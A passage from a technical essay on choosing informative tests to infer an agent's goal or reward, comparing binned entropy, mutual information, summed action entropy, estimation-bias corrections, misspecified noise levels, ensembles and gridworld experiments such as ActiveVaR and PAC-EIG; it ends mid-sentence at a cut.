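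Wider bins give some protection because policies in the same bin count as identical, but how much depends on where the edges fall. Any even number of bins puts an edge at 0.5, between the two probabilities in test D, so D scores 1 bit. Any odd number up to 49 puts both probabilities in the middle bin, so D scores zero. The examiner has no good reason to prefer ten bins to eleven, but D ties for first place with ten and for last with eleven.

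If she has a finite list of hypotheses and uses narrow enough bins, each test with two actions scores exactly the entropy of its grouping, which is the limit of Iₙ. The criterion then ranks tests by how much she would learn from unlimited runs. In the example with four goals, it gives the graded test 2 bits and the clean test 1, which is the right order only for five or more runs. Lopes and colleagues use the criterion to request single actions, each of which may give much less information than the limit.

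Averaging over the actions causes a separate problem when there are more than two actions. Suppose a level offers ten actions, and each of two goals makes the agent take a different one with certainty. Two of the ten probabilities depend on the goal and the other eight are always zero, so the level scores only 0.2 bits, even though one run would identify the goal. Test D, with its ten-bin score of 1, would rank far above it.

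The criterion works well when the expert is nearly deterministic. In the first demonstration by Lopes and colleagues, an expert moves left or right along a line of 21 positions toward the peak of a reward function, and the learner has to find the peak. They set the expert's β to 500, so it almost always moves in the better direction. Nearly every action probability falls in the lowest or highest bin, so the entropy of the bins is almost the same as predictive entropy, which equals mutual information for deterministic policies. With the peak at 0.15, the learner asked about positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly as it would by repeated halving.

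### A counterexample and its missing bins

Bajgar and colleagues object that a learner that chooses queries by entropy over policies can end up querying a state where it already knows the best action. Their example has two states with two actions each, and an expert with β = 2.

In the first state, the first action has a reward of 5 or 7 with equal probability, and the second has a reward of 1, so the first is better either way. In the second state, each action independently has a reward of 2 with probability 0.1 or 3 with probability 0.9, so the learner doesn't know which is better, or whether they are tied.

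The Boltzmann formula gives the expert's probability of taking the first action. In the first state, this probability is 0.99966 if the reward is 5 and 0.999994 if it is 7. These two values are equally likely and count as different policies, so the entropy over policies is 1 bit. In the second state, the two rewards are equal with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and the expert then takes each action with probability 0.5. The first action is better with probability 0.09, in which case the expert takes it with probability 0.88, and worse with probability 0.09, in which case the expert takes it with probability 0.12. The entropy of the distribution (0.82, 0.09, 0.09) is 0.860 bits, so the criterion selects the first state, which has the higher entropy.

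Bajgar and colleagues present this as a conflict between learning about the expert's policy and learning which action to take, but the first state is also a poor choice for a learner whose only goal is to identify the reward. One action there provides about 0.00015 bits of mutual information, compared with 0.085 in the second state. To tell a reward of 5 from a reward of 7, the learner has to see the expert make a mistake, which happens about once in 3,000 actions in one case and once in 163,000 in the other. It would need more than 9,000 demonstrations to reduce its error rate to 5 percent.

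The two scores in the example, 0.860 and 1, come from treating every distinct probability as a separate value. Lopes and colleagues' definition puts the probabilities in bins first. With ten bins, both probabilities in the first state fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, so that state scores 0. The second state's probabilities, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, fall in three different bins, so its score stays at 0.860. The original criterion therefore selects the second state, which is the right one. The learner would need at least 2,982 bins to reproduce the failure, because with fewer bins no edge falls between 0.99966 and 0.999994. Bajgar and colleagues used ten bins in their experiments, so the example doesn't describe the method they tested.

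The objection still holds with different numbers. Suppose the first action in the first state has a reward of 1.75 or 2.25 instead of 5 or 7. That action is still certainly the better one, and the expert takes it with probability 0.82 or 0.92. With ten bins, the bin edge at 0.9 separates these probabilities, so the first state again scores 1 bit and ranks above the second. Yet observing one action in the first state provides 0.019 bits about the reward, less than a quarter of what the second state provides, and no information about which action is better.

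### Information from a trajectory

If the examiner lets the agent keep acting, the outcome is a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. Unlike in repeated runs, the agent's actions in a trajectory determine which situations come next.

The *chain rule* divides the information in a trajectory into contributions from its steps. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) states it as a lemma for the components of any vector. If the examiner knows how actions lead to new states, only the actions contribute:

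I(τ; g | s₀) = Σ I(aₜ; g | hₜ), summing over the steps t,

where hₜ is everything she has seen up to and including state sₜ. Each term is the mutual information of a single action, computed with the beliefs she would hold at that point and averaged over the histories that could have led there.

Using her original beliefs at every step can overstate the information she gains. Suppose a level consists of two junctions in a row, each like test B. Under her original beliefs, each junction gives 0.714 bits, for a total of 1.43, but she has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. Once she has seen the first move, the second gives 0.167 bits on average, so the correct total is 0.881.

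Using the examiner's original beliefs to score a later step can also understate how much that step will reveal. Suppose two rare goals, each with probability 0.01, are the only ones that lead the agent through a certain door. In the room behind it, one goal makes the agent turn left and the other makes it turn right. Under all the other goals, an agent placed in the room would turn left or right with equal probability. Under the original beliefs, a turn in that room gives 0.02 bits of information about the goal, because 98 percent of the probability belongs to goals under which the turn is random. But an examiner who sees the agent enter the room knows that it has one of the two rare goals, so its next turn gives one bit.

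The rest of the world may be random too. A platform may move unpredictably, or the floor may be slippery. The probability of a trajectory under goal g is

P(τ | g, s₀) = Π π(aₜ | sₜ, g) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), multiplying over the steps t,

where T is the probability that an action leads to the next state. Mutual information is the expected logarithm of P(τ | g, s₀) / P(τ | s₀). The factors T don't depend on the goal, so they appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel:

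I(τ; g | s₀) = E log₂ [Π π(aₜ | sₜ, g) / Σ P(g′) Π π(aₜ | sₜ, g′)].

T still affects the score, because it determines which states the agent reaches and therefore which trajectories the expectation covers. But a slippery floor adds nothing to the score by itself, however unpredictable it makes the agent's route. Scoring levels by the predictive entropy of the whole trajectory would instead favor slippery ones. The cancellation requires the examiner to know T and see the actions themselves. If she sees only where the agent ends up, she can mistake a slip for a choice, and the slipperiness adds noise to her evidence.

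The denominator multiplies the probabilities along the trajectory for each goal, then averages over the goals. Averaging first and then multiplying would treat the agent as if it could change its goal at every step. At the two junctions, the agent moves the same way twice with probability 0.905, whichever goal it has. The average policy is fifty-fifty at each junction, so multiplying its probabilities would put the chance of moving the same way twice at 0.5.

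Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) follow the correct order in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They sample possible rewards from the learner's current beliefs, simulate expert trajectories under each reward, and average the probability of each whole trajectory over the sampled rewards. Sampling is hard to avoid because five actions over 15 steps allow about 30 billion action sequences. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since extended the reward version of the score from small grid worlds to a simulated lunar lander.

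The formula that Bajgar and colleagues later gave for PAC-EIG averages the expert's action probabilities over all the rewards with the same correctness labels, one state at a time, and then multiplies these averages along the trajectory. This is exact for a single action, but over several steps it leaves out the evidence from earlier actions about which of those rewards is true. For example, if two equally likely rewards with the same labels give an action probabilities of 0.73 and 0.98, the expert takes it twice in a row with probability 0.75, but the formula gives 0.73. The gap is small here but can grow with the length of the trajectory.

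Bajgar and colleagues also state that a trajectory provides at least as much information as a query about any single state along it. This is always true for the starting state, because the later terms in the chain rule can't be negative. It may not hold for a state the agent only sometimes reaches. If the agent passes a decisive junction in one trajectory out of 100, asking about that junction directly could provide far more information than the average trajectory.

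### Adding up action entropies

Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a simpler score for trajectories in 2023. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner averages the hypothesized policies into one policy, π̄, imagines the expert following it from a starting state, and adds up the entropy of the next action at every state along the way:

K(s₀) = E [Σ H(π̄(· | sₜ))], summing over the steps t of trajectories that follow π̄.

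At each step, H(π̄(· | sₜ)) is the predictive entropy under the learner's original beliefs. The score therefore doesn't subtract within-hypothesis entropy, as mutual information does. It also uses the same beliefs throughout the trajectory, both to compute the entropies and to simulate the route.

A pair of junctions like test A scores 2 bits, and so does a pair like test B, although the A pair provides no information about the goal and the B pair provides 0.881 bits. The imagined trajectories are also unrealistic, because half of those through the two B junctions move one way and then the other, which an agent with either goal would do less than 10 percent of the time.

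The score is a sum of entropies, so it also grows with the length of the trajectory, even when the learner has nothing left to learn. A ten-step corridor where every junction is like test E provides no information about the goal but scores 2.86 bits, while a level that ends after a single junction like test B scores 1 bit.

The "jail" square combines these faults. All five actions there are equivalent, so each step adds log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits to the score. The trajectory would never end, so Bajgar and colleagues had to cut it off after 15 steps, which gives it 34.8 bits. No trajectory of that length can score higher, so the learner keeps asking the expert to start in jail.

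Subtracting the average within-hypothesis entropy at each step would reduce the jail's score to zero. The result would be a sum of one-step mutual informations under the original beliefs, which would still count the second B junction as heavily as the first and undervalue the room behind the door.

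## When the estimate of a policy's randomness is wrong

Mutual information gives every useless test a score of zero only if the examiner subtracts the right amount of within-hypothesis entropy. So far she has known each hypothesized policy exactly, but in practice she has to estimate it or assume a model of it. If she subtracts 0.3 bits too little for a coin toss, the toss will score 0.3 bits and outrank test C, which scores 0.172 bits.

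### False disagreement from counting actions

Suppose the examiner can't calculate how an agent with each goal would act, but she has trained one agent for each goal hypothesis and can run each agent in any test. The simplest method is to count each agent's actions, treat the frequencies as probabilities and put them into the formula. This gives the *plug-in estimate*.

The plug-in estimate makes agents look more predictable than they are. In 20 runs, an agent that picks evenly among ten actions will take some of them four times and others not at all, so the entropy of its observed action frequencies is lower than the entropy of its policy. Another agent with the same policy will favor different actions by chance, and the two will seem to disagree.

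Neuroscientists have the same problem when they measure how much a neuron's response reveals about a stimulus. The stimulus corresponds to the goal and the response to the action. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, worked out the average error. With M hypotheses, A reachable actions and N runs in all, the plug-in estimate of mutual information is too high by about

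(M − 1)(A − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

provided that every action is possible under every hypothesis.

The formula comes from the errors in the two entropy estimates. An entropy estimate from n runs is too low by about (A − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. The examiner estimates predictive entropy from all N runs. If she splits them evenly among the M hypotheses, she has only N/M runs to estimate each within-hypothesis entropy, so the error in those estimates is M times larger and she subtracts too little.

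With five hypotheses, 20 runs of each and ten actions, the estimate of predictive entropy is too low by 0.065 bits on average and the estimate of average within-hypothesis entropy is too low by 0.325, so the estimated disagreement is 0.26 bits too high. With two actions, it is only 0.03 bits too high. These figures come from a large-sample approximation, and 20 runs is a small sample for ten actions. If all ten actions are equally likely under every hypothesis, the exact average error in the estimated disagreement is about 0.31 bits.

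A junction with ten equivalent exits would therefore usually outrank a two-action test with a true value of 0.2 bits. But if every policy is deterministic, one run of each agent gives its policy exactly, so there is no error. The plug-in estimate thus brings back some of the preference for noisy tests that the subtraction was meant to remove. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, point out that averaging many of these estimates reduces their random scatter but not this systematic error.

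The error also grows when the examiner records outcomes in more detail. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, warn that neuroscientists who don't correct for it may conclude that the timing of a neuron's spikes matters when only their number does. Similarly, five moves, each left or right, can form 32 sequences but only six counts of moves to the right. With five hypotheses and 1,000 runs, recording the sequence adds about 0.09 bits of false information, while recording the count adds about 0.014 bits, so the examiner might conclude that the order of the moves reveals the goal when it doesn't.

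### Correcting the estimate

The direct remedy is to subtract the formula's value from the estimate, but she has to know how many actions each agent can take. Counting only the actions she has seen makes the correction too small, and counting every listed action makes it too large if some agents never take some of them. Panzeri and Treves estimate the number with Bayes' rule instead. They simulated 16 stimuli and 16 kinds of response, many of which never followed a given stimulus. The plug-in estimate needed about 256 runs per stimulus to come within a few percent of the true value, and the corrected estimate needed about 16.

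Another correction relies on the error shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/N. The examiner computes the score from all her runs, from each half and from each quarter, then extrapolates to an unlimited number of runs.

She can also estimate the error by shuffling the hypothesis labels. She keeps the recorded actions but reassigns at random which agent produced each one, then recomputes the mutual information. The shuffled labels have no real connection to the actions, so any mutual information she still measures is error. She repeats this, say, 100 times and subtracts the average from her original estimate.

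Panzeri and Treves show that subtracting the shuffled estimate works only if every action is possible under every hypothesis. Suppose five goals each lead to a different action with certainty. The plug-in estimate is exactly right, at 2.32 bits, but shuffling makes each goal appear to allow all five actions and produces about 0.12 bits of false information. Subtracting those 0.12 bits would make an excellent test look less informative than it is. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports the same pattern in its data: the corrected estimates are slightly too low for high values but more accurate for low ones. This suits the examiner, whose main concern is to keep useless tests from looking informative.

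None of these corrections removes the chance variation in the scores. By the same approximation, the highest plug-in score among 100 useless ten-action tests would typically be about 0.43 bits, and subtracting 0.26 still leaves 0.17. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* uses a stricter rule, counting a neuron as informative only if its score exceeds all 100 shuffled scores. A useless test would pass about once in 101 attempts, so an examiner who screens 1,000 of them should still expect about ten to pass. She can guard against this by running new simulations for the top-ranked tests and scoring them only on those runs.

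In this literature, "shuffling" can also mean rearranging the parts of a response among runs with the same stimulus, while leaving the stimulus labels unchanged. Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, recommend using this procedure together with one of the general corrections. An examiner could use it for sequences of moves, but it has no effect on a single action, which has only one part.

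She needs none of this if she can read the action probabilities directly from the trained policies or compute them with the Boltzmann model, because she can then calculate each within-hypothesis entropy exactly instead of estimating it from action frequencies.

### Too few sampled hypotheses

When the examiner knows the action probabilities but can sample only a few hypotheses, the error has the opposite sign. *BALD and BED* shows that the usual estimate, which applies the mutual-information formula to the sampled policies, is on average never above the true mutual information. Foster and his collaborators had already proved this in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (2019) for *prior contrastive estimation*, an estimator with the same expected value.

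*Optimal experimental design* explains that mutual information compares each policy with the average policy. In a small sample, each policy makes up a large part of the average, so it looks closer to the average than it should. If the sample contains only one hypothesis, its policy is the average, and every test scores zero.

Test B is worth 0.714 bits. If the examiner draws two hypotheses at random, they are the same goal half the time, and the score is 0. The other half of the time the score is 0.714, so the estimate averages 0.357 bits.

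This error can make her overlook a good test, especially one that would reveal an unlikely goal. If a goal has a probability of 0.05, ten draws will miss it 60 percent of the time, and a test whose only use is to reveal that goal will then score zero. The error can't make a useless test look informative. In tests A and E every hypothesis has the same policy, so any sample gives a score of exactly zero.

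*BALD and BED* suggests that the examiner check her estimate by computing a second one, which compares each policy with the average of the *other* sampled policies. The expected value of this second estimate is never below the true value. If the two estimates are close, she has sampled enough hypotheses. For test B, the two estimates have these averages:

| Hypotheses drawn | Usual estimate (bits) | Estimate that leaves each policy out of its own average (bits) |
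|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.357 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.653 | 0.790 |
| 100 | 0.708 | 0.720 |

*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) uses bounds of this kind for whole sequences of experiments. It trains a program to raise the lower bound and uses the upper bound to check how far the lower one might be below the true value.

The trajectory method of Bajgar and colleagues also includes each sampled reward in its own average, which biases its scores downward. They reduce the computation needed for sampling by running more of their simulations from starting states that could still be the best. In one of their experiments, this matched the results of spreading about twice as many simulations evenly across the starting states.

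An examiner who counts actions and samples few hypotheses makes both errors. They have opposite signs, but she can't rely on them to cancel, because one depends on the number of runs and the other on the number of hypotheses.

### A wrong value of β

An exact formula still gives a wrong estimate if the examiner puts the wrong noise level into it. Suppose that moving right is worth 0.2 more than moving left under "go right", and 0.2 less under "get the coin". The examiner assumes the agent follows the Boltzmann model with β = 10, so it should make the better move with probability 0.88, and she expects 0.47 bits from the test. If the true β is 1, the probability is only 0.55 and the test yields 0.007 bits.

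The wrong β can change which test she picks. Suppose that in another test, moving right is worth 4 more under "go right", while an agent that wants the coin is indifferent. With β = 10, this test is worth 0.31 bits, less than the first test, so she would choose the first. With β = 1, it is worth 0.26 bits, more than 30 times as much as the first.

She also misreads the result. Using β = 10, she calculates that a move right favors "go right" by e² to 1, or about 7 to 1, which raises that goal's probability from 0.50 to 0.88. With the correct β = 1, the odds would be only 1.2 to 1 and the probability 0.55. More runs make her more confident without making her much more accurate. After 25 runs, she has about an 18 percent chance of giving the wrong goal a probability above 0.99.

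If she sets β too low instead, she will undervalue this test and draw weaker conclusions from it than she could. This wastes runs but is less likely to leave her certain of the wrong goal. These effects can reverse when both goals favor the same move. Suppose moving right is worth 1 more under one goal and 3 more under the other. With β = 1, the difference in how reliably the agent moves right provides 0.07 bits. With β = 10, the agent almost always moves right under both goals, so the test provides almost no information. Assuming too high a β would therefore make her reject a test that could have helped.

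She can't detect the mistake from one run of the first test, because her forecast is fifty-fifty for either β and the agent does move right about half the time if the goals are equally likely. Repeating the test would reveal it, since the agent should make the same move in both runs 79 percent of the time with β = 10, but only 50.5 percent of the time with β = 1.

Twenty runs are usually enough to tell whether β is 10 or 1. In a series of twenty, the agent would make each move at least seven times with a probability of less than 1 percent if β = 10, whichever goal it had, and about 85 percent if β = 1. The examiner must reset the level before each run and let the agent draw new random numbers, because an agent that reuses a random seed will repeat its moves and look deterministic.

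This check works because the agent's behavior should be equally random under both goals. Otherwise, an even split could be evidence about the goal instead of about β. She can avoid this confusion by using a test such as Test E, where moving right has the same advantage under every goal. Test E provides no information about the goal, but the share of moves to the right shows how reliably this agent takes the better action.

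If she can't measure β first, she can include it in her uncertainty by treating it as a nuisance parameter and averaging over it, as Houlsby and colleagues do with such parameters. Suppose she considers β = 1 and β = 10 equally likely. For each goal, she averages the two policies, which gives the better move in the first test a probability of 0.72. That test's score falls from 0.47 bits to 0.14, while the other test scores 0.28, so she now correctly chooses the other test. One move in the first test also changes the odds between goals by a factor of only 2.5. When she repeats a test, she should calculate the probability of the whole series of actions for each β and then average, because the agent has the same β in every run.

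*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) offers a more general way to be cautious when an examiner suspects her model is wrong but doesn't know how. Its score is approximately the expected information gain minus a penalty for designs whose realized gain varies a lot. But the examiner still calculates the penalty from her assumed policies, so she needs repeated runs to find out whether those policies are wrong.

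### Learned ensembles in place of listed goals

An examiner with no list of goals might train several neural networks, each starting from different random weights, to predict the agent's actions from its past behavior. She can treat this *ensemble* as a committee, using the average entropy of its members' predictions to estimate the noise and their mutual information to measure the disagreement. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard in active learning, but researchers dispute whether it separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

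Much of the evidence against the split comes from image classifiers. Mucsányi and colleagues compared many methods in 2024 and found that their estimates of the two uncertainties rose and fell together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports rank correlations of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A correlation alone doesn't prove that the split has failed, since blurry images may be both ambiguous and rare in the training data. A better test is whether estimated disagreement stays the same when only the true noise changes. *Not Just How Much, But Where* describes a study that used this test and also checked whether each estimate follows the uncertainty it should measure. Ensembles did best, but no method fully passed both tests. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work by Tomov and colleagues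 in which existing estimators did little better than chance once the data contained substantial noise.

This is a serious problem for an examiner who relies on an ensemble, because she most needs the estimate on noisy tests. Large networks may also agree too much. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, the share of total uncertainty that came from disagreement fell to about 20 percent. Networks that predict the coin agent's moves could also agree too much. If they have seen only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, all of them might predict "right" when the coin is to the left, and test B would score close to zero. The listed hypotheses "get the coin" and "go right" predict different moves in test B however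 little data the examiner has.

Part of the loss comes from having few networks in the ensemble. Suppose the forecast gives an unlikely move a probability of 0.05, so predictive entropy is 0.286 bits. If all of this came from disagreement, 1 network in 20 would be certain of the unlikely move. An ensemble of two can't represent that. Its disagreement is greatest when one network gives the unlikely move a probability of 0.10 and the other rules it out. Even then, disagreement is only 0.052 bits, and the other 0.234 bits count as noise. Christensen and colleagues prove that this is the maximum for two outcomes and conjecture a similar limit for more than two. With N members, the limit matters when the average noise is below 1/N bits, so a larger ensemble reduces the problem. However, they say this limit is not the only reason disagreement shrinks in larger networks.

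The limit applies when committee members have equal weight, including when the examiner draws a small committee from a list of goals. It disappears if she keeps the whole list and weights each goal by its probability. For example, two goals with deterministic policies and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 can give 0.286 bits of disagreement and no noise.

If she has to use an ensemble, she can try to calibrate it. *JUCAL* (2026) adjusts an ensemble's predictions with two constants, one mainly for the noise and the other mainly for the disagreement, though it notes that no calibration method can change one without affecting the other at all.

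### Objections that also apply to a list of goals

Some critics object to mutual information itself, however the examiner obtains the policies. *An Isotropic Approach* summarizes a 2023 critique by Wimmer and colleagues, which tests mutual information against properties a measure of ignorance should have. One is that the measure should be highest when the observer knows nothing. If the examiner considers every probability that the agent moves right, from 0 to 1, equally plausible, mutual information is 0.28 bits. If she knows that the agent either always moves right or always moves left, it is 1 bit, although she knows more about the agent than in the first case.

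This is a good reason not to use the score as a measure of ignorance. But it isn't a reason to avoid using the score to choose tests, because she does learn more from one action in the second case.

Another desired property is that the score shouldn't change when every prediction shifts by the same amount. Mutual information lacks this property. For two equally likely goals, it is 0.007 bits when the agent moves right with probability 0.45 under one and 0.55 under the other, and 0.021 bits when those probabilities are 0.85 and 0.95. Again, the examiner should want this difference, because the agent is less random in the second test and each run provides about three times as much evidence. *An Isotropic Approach* recommends measuring disagreement by the variance of the probabilities. The variance has the desired property, but because it is 0.0025 in both tests, it doesn't reflect the difference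 in randomness.

Another failure listed in *An Isotropic Approach* is that the difference between the predictive entropy and the predictions' average entropy doesn't rise when the predictions spread further apart around the same average. That can't happen with the exact formula. The average prediction stays the same, so the predictive entropy does too. Because entropy is concave, spreading the predictions out can only lower their average entropy, so the difference can't fall.

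*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that the split between randomness and disagreement depends on what one counts as the model, just as a random forest can be counted as one model or as many trees. The same is true of a list of goals, but by asking which goal the agent has, the examiner has already chosen to count each goal as a separate model.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection that is harder to dismiss. Researchers often use average within-hypothesis entropy to estimate the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and mutual information to estimate the uncertainty that the data would remove. The paper shows that both estimates can be very inaccurate. It suggests that mutual information is better understood as a short-run reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is still useful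 for choosing data.

Test C has a predictive entropy of 0.811 bits, of which 0.640 is average within-hypothesis entropy and 0.172 is mutual information. But after unlimited runs, the uncertainty about the agent's next move would be 0.286 bits if its goal is "go right" and 0.993 if it is "get the coin", never 0.640. Learning the goal would reduce her uncertainty about the move by 0.525 bits in the first case and increase it by 0.182 in the second. The score of 0.172 is the average reduction, counting the increase as negative, so it is right on average if her probabilities and policies are right, but wrong for either agent she might be testing.

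Listing the goals doesn't guarantee that the policies are right. Both entropies describe what the examiner believes, and the agent may have a goal she didn't list. If it moved right in only 20 percent of runs of test C, neither 0.55 nor 0.95 would fit, and she could usually detect the mismatch with 30 runs. Bayes' rule alone would not reveal it, because it only compares the listed goals with each other.

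## Experiments that ran the criteria side by side

Researchers have compared several of these criteria by giving each the same learning problem and the same number of tests. The answers come from simulated experts, labeled data or people. None of the experiments below tests hypotheses about a trained agent's goals. The closest are gridworld experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, in which a learner tries to infer an unknown reward from a simulated expert's behavior.

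### The jail gridworld

In their 2024 workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues used a 6-by-6 grid. Reaching the goal square gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode, and an ordinary square gives −1. The learner is given these rewards and the locations of the mud, water and lava squares, but not their penalties, each of which can be anything from 0 to 100. One corner is the "jail". At each step the learner picks a starting square, and a Boltzmann expert with β = 1 provides a trajectory from there.

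The researchers compared information gain about the reward with summed action entropy, which adds up predictive entropy along a trajectory. They also included random choice and *Q-value entropy*, which picks the square where the learner is least certain about the actions' values. They ran each method on the same 10 random draws of the penalties. For each method, they measured how much uncertainty about the penalties remained and how much reward a policy based on the learner's beliefs would earn.

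Information gain did best on both measures. With summed action entropy, the learner requested demonstrations only from the jail, so it learned nothing about the penalties. With information gain, the learner avoided the jail even though the program estimated the gain from just 20 sampled rewards, because a test on which all hypotheses agree scores zero whatever rewards are sampled.

Q-value entropy beat random choice at first but later fell behind it, because it kept choosing squares where more demonstrations could not reduce the uncertainty. This can happen even when the expert is perfectly predictable. For example, an expert who starts on lava will leave at once whether the penalty is 50 or 90, so its moves don't show which penalty is correct. But every action there is worth at least 40 less if the penalty is 90, so the Q-value entropy stays high.

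For their 2025 paper, Bajgar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more reliable expert (β = 4) and 16 random instances. They tested Reward-EIG, which measures information about the reward, and PAC-EIG, which measures information about whether the apprentice's actions are good enough. Both led to an optimal policy within 10 steps in all 16 instances. Summed action entropy again chose the jail every time.

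This result shows that action entropy can fail completely, but the researchers included the jail as a counterexample. Grids with random rewards are a fairer test of how much this flaw matters elsewhere.

### Random grids

In the random grids, every square has its own reward, usually between −10 and 10. The workshop paper used 16 grids of 7 by 7 squares and a very noisy expert (β = 1). Summed action entropy beat random choice at first and then leveled off. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that high entropy is a good sign of useful information early, when the learner knows little. Later, much of the remaining entropy comes from the expert's own randomness. The same thing happened with the coin agent, where running test B once lowered that test's entropy and left test A with the highest score.

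The 2025 paper used 8-by-8 grids and an expert with β = 2. Summed action entropy stopped producing significant improvements after about 50 of the 150 steps. Bajgar and colleagues found that it got stuck on squares where several actions were similarly good.

Some actions always tie exactly at the edge of the grid, which includes 28 of the 64 squares in an 8 by 8 grid. An agent that walks into the edge stays where it is, so in a corner three of the five actions have the same result: staying put and walking into either wall. If the corner has a high reward, the expert may want to stay there and will then choose evenly among the three. That leaves about 1.58 bits of entropy, which no number of demonstrations can remove.

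Choosing tests by either information-gain score, Reward-EIG or PAC-EIG, left the learner with less uncertainty about the reward and less regret than choosing them by summed action entropy. Both scores also did better than entropy over policies. They performed about equally well on both measures, so in these grids it made little difference whether the learner tried to learn the reward or the best actions.

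The choice of target mattered more in a third experiment, which used 10-by-10 grids with only two possible starting squares and β = 4. The version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to squares the apprentice expects to visit performed best. By step 50 its regret had reached zero, and the learner could be 90 percent sure that its policy was within 0.1 of the best possible total reward. Plain PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG performed about equally, and clearly worse than the weighted version. All three scores subtract the expert's randomness, so the weighted version's advantage must have come from asking about more relevant squares.

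The experiment is also much better evidence of the method's speed than the theorem is. With these settings, the theorem gives plain PAC-EIG an upper bound of about 9 trillion demonstrations to meet the same condition.

The workshop paper also compared letting an agent keep playing with resetting it after each action. The learner got more information from a whole trajectory than from a single action. But trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner did better still when it used the same number of steps on single actions, each from a square it chose. In the jail grid, one action was nearly as useful as a whole trajectory because almost all the information came from a few squares. An examiner who can easily reset the agent should therefore consider choosing each situation separately.

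### A risk measure that matched information gain

*ActiveVaR*, an older method that Brown, Cui and Niekum introduced in 2018, roughly matched both information-gain scores on the 8 by 8 grids. On the 10 by 10 grids, it did about as well as Reward-EIG and plain PAC-EIG but worse than the weighted version. ActiveVaR doesn't use entropy. For each square, the learner calculates how much reward its current policy could lose from there under each hypothesis. It then takes a high percentile of those losses, the 95th in these experiments, and queries the square with the largest result.

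The coin tests suggest why this works. Suppose an apprentice must choose the move that the agent's goal favors, and loses the difference in value between the two moves if it chooses wrong. If the agent follows the Boltzmann model, this difference is the log odds that the agent picks the better move, divided by β. The possible losses are as follows when the two goals are equally likely.

| Test | Possible loss, multiplied by β | Mutual information (bits) |
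|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2.94 | 0.714 |
| C | 0 | 0.172 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.0003 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Test A scores zero because neither move is a mistake, and E scores zero because the apprentice already chooses the right move. B scores about 74 times as much as D. A mistake loses a lot of value only where one action is much better than the other. A Boltzmann expert chooses reliably in those situations, so ActiveVaR avoids noisy tests even though it doesn't measure noise.

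This depends on the randomness having the Boltzmann form. If the expert's errors had some other cause, such as a controller that malfunctions in certain places, ActiveVaR could keep choosing those places. ActiveVaR also gives test C a score of zero, because both goals favor a move to the right. That is fine for an apprentice who only needs to know where to go, but an examiner who wants to know the agent's goal would miss a useful test.

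Bajgar and colleagues give an example where ActiveVaR chooses badly even for an apprentice. At one junction, one action earns 2 and the other loses 2, and both lead to a second junction where one action earns 10 and the other loses 10. The learner doesn't know which action is better at either junction. ActiveVaR asks about the earlier junction because the possible loss from there is larger, since a mistake there can be followed by a worse one. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking about the earlier junction leaves an expected loss of 9.5, while asking about the later one would leave an expected loss of 1.

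Reward-EIG would not solve this problem. A reliable expert's answer provides almost exactly 1 bit at either junction, so the two junctions score almost the same. PAC-EIG would choose the later junction only if the learner tolerates mistakes as small as the one at the earlier junction.

### An expert that matched the learner's model

The setup of these experiments favored information gain. The expert followed exactly the Boltzmann policy that the learner assumed, the learner knew β, and the true rewards came from the same distribution as the learner's initial beliefs. The results therefore don't show how well information gain works when the hypothesized policies have the wrong amount of randomness.

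The researchers had to estimate the remaining uncertainty about the reward from samples. In the 10 by 10 grids, where the reward consists of 100 numbers, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the samples. Regret is more reliable evidence than these estimates because they could calculate it from the true reward.

Using a simpler score saved almost no computing time. At each step, the program took between about 5 seconds and 5 minutes to sample possible rewards, and computing any of the scores from those samples took negligible time.

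A trained agent would be a harder case because its behavior isn't generated from the learner's own model and might not fit the Boltzmann formula under any of the listed goals. Brown and Young's records of trained agents choosing between pairs of objects could support a first comparison. A program could select pairs by predictive entropy or by mutual information, look up the agent's recorded choices, and count how many episodes each method needs to predict the choices on the remaining pairs.

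### Noisy and noise-free data

Researchers had seen predictive entropy fail on noisy data long before the gridworld experiments. In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues compared predictive entropy with BALD on two-class classification problems, where the learner picks a data point and finds out its class. They also tested random choice, committees of 2 and 100 members that cast hard votes, and several other methods.

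Three artificial datasets were designed to be difficult. One, called "block in the middle", has a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. Another has a block of uninformative points far from the boundary. The third resembles a checkerboard, with separate groups of points from each class and no label noise.

Predictive entropy and both committees did poorly on the block in the middle. The model behind the experiment makes it easy to see why. Each point has a hidden score f, and its label is positive with probability Φ(f), the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below f. When f is 0, the label is a coin toss. Suppose the learner's belief about f at some point is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². The predictive entropy of the label is then 1 bit, whatever the variance. The BALD score is approximately

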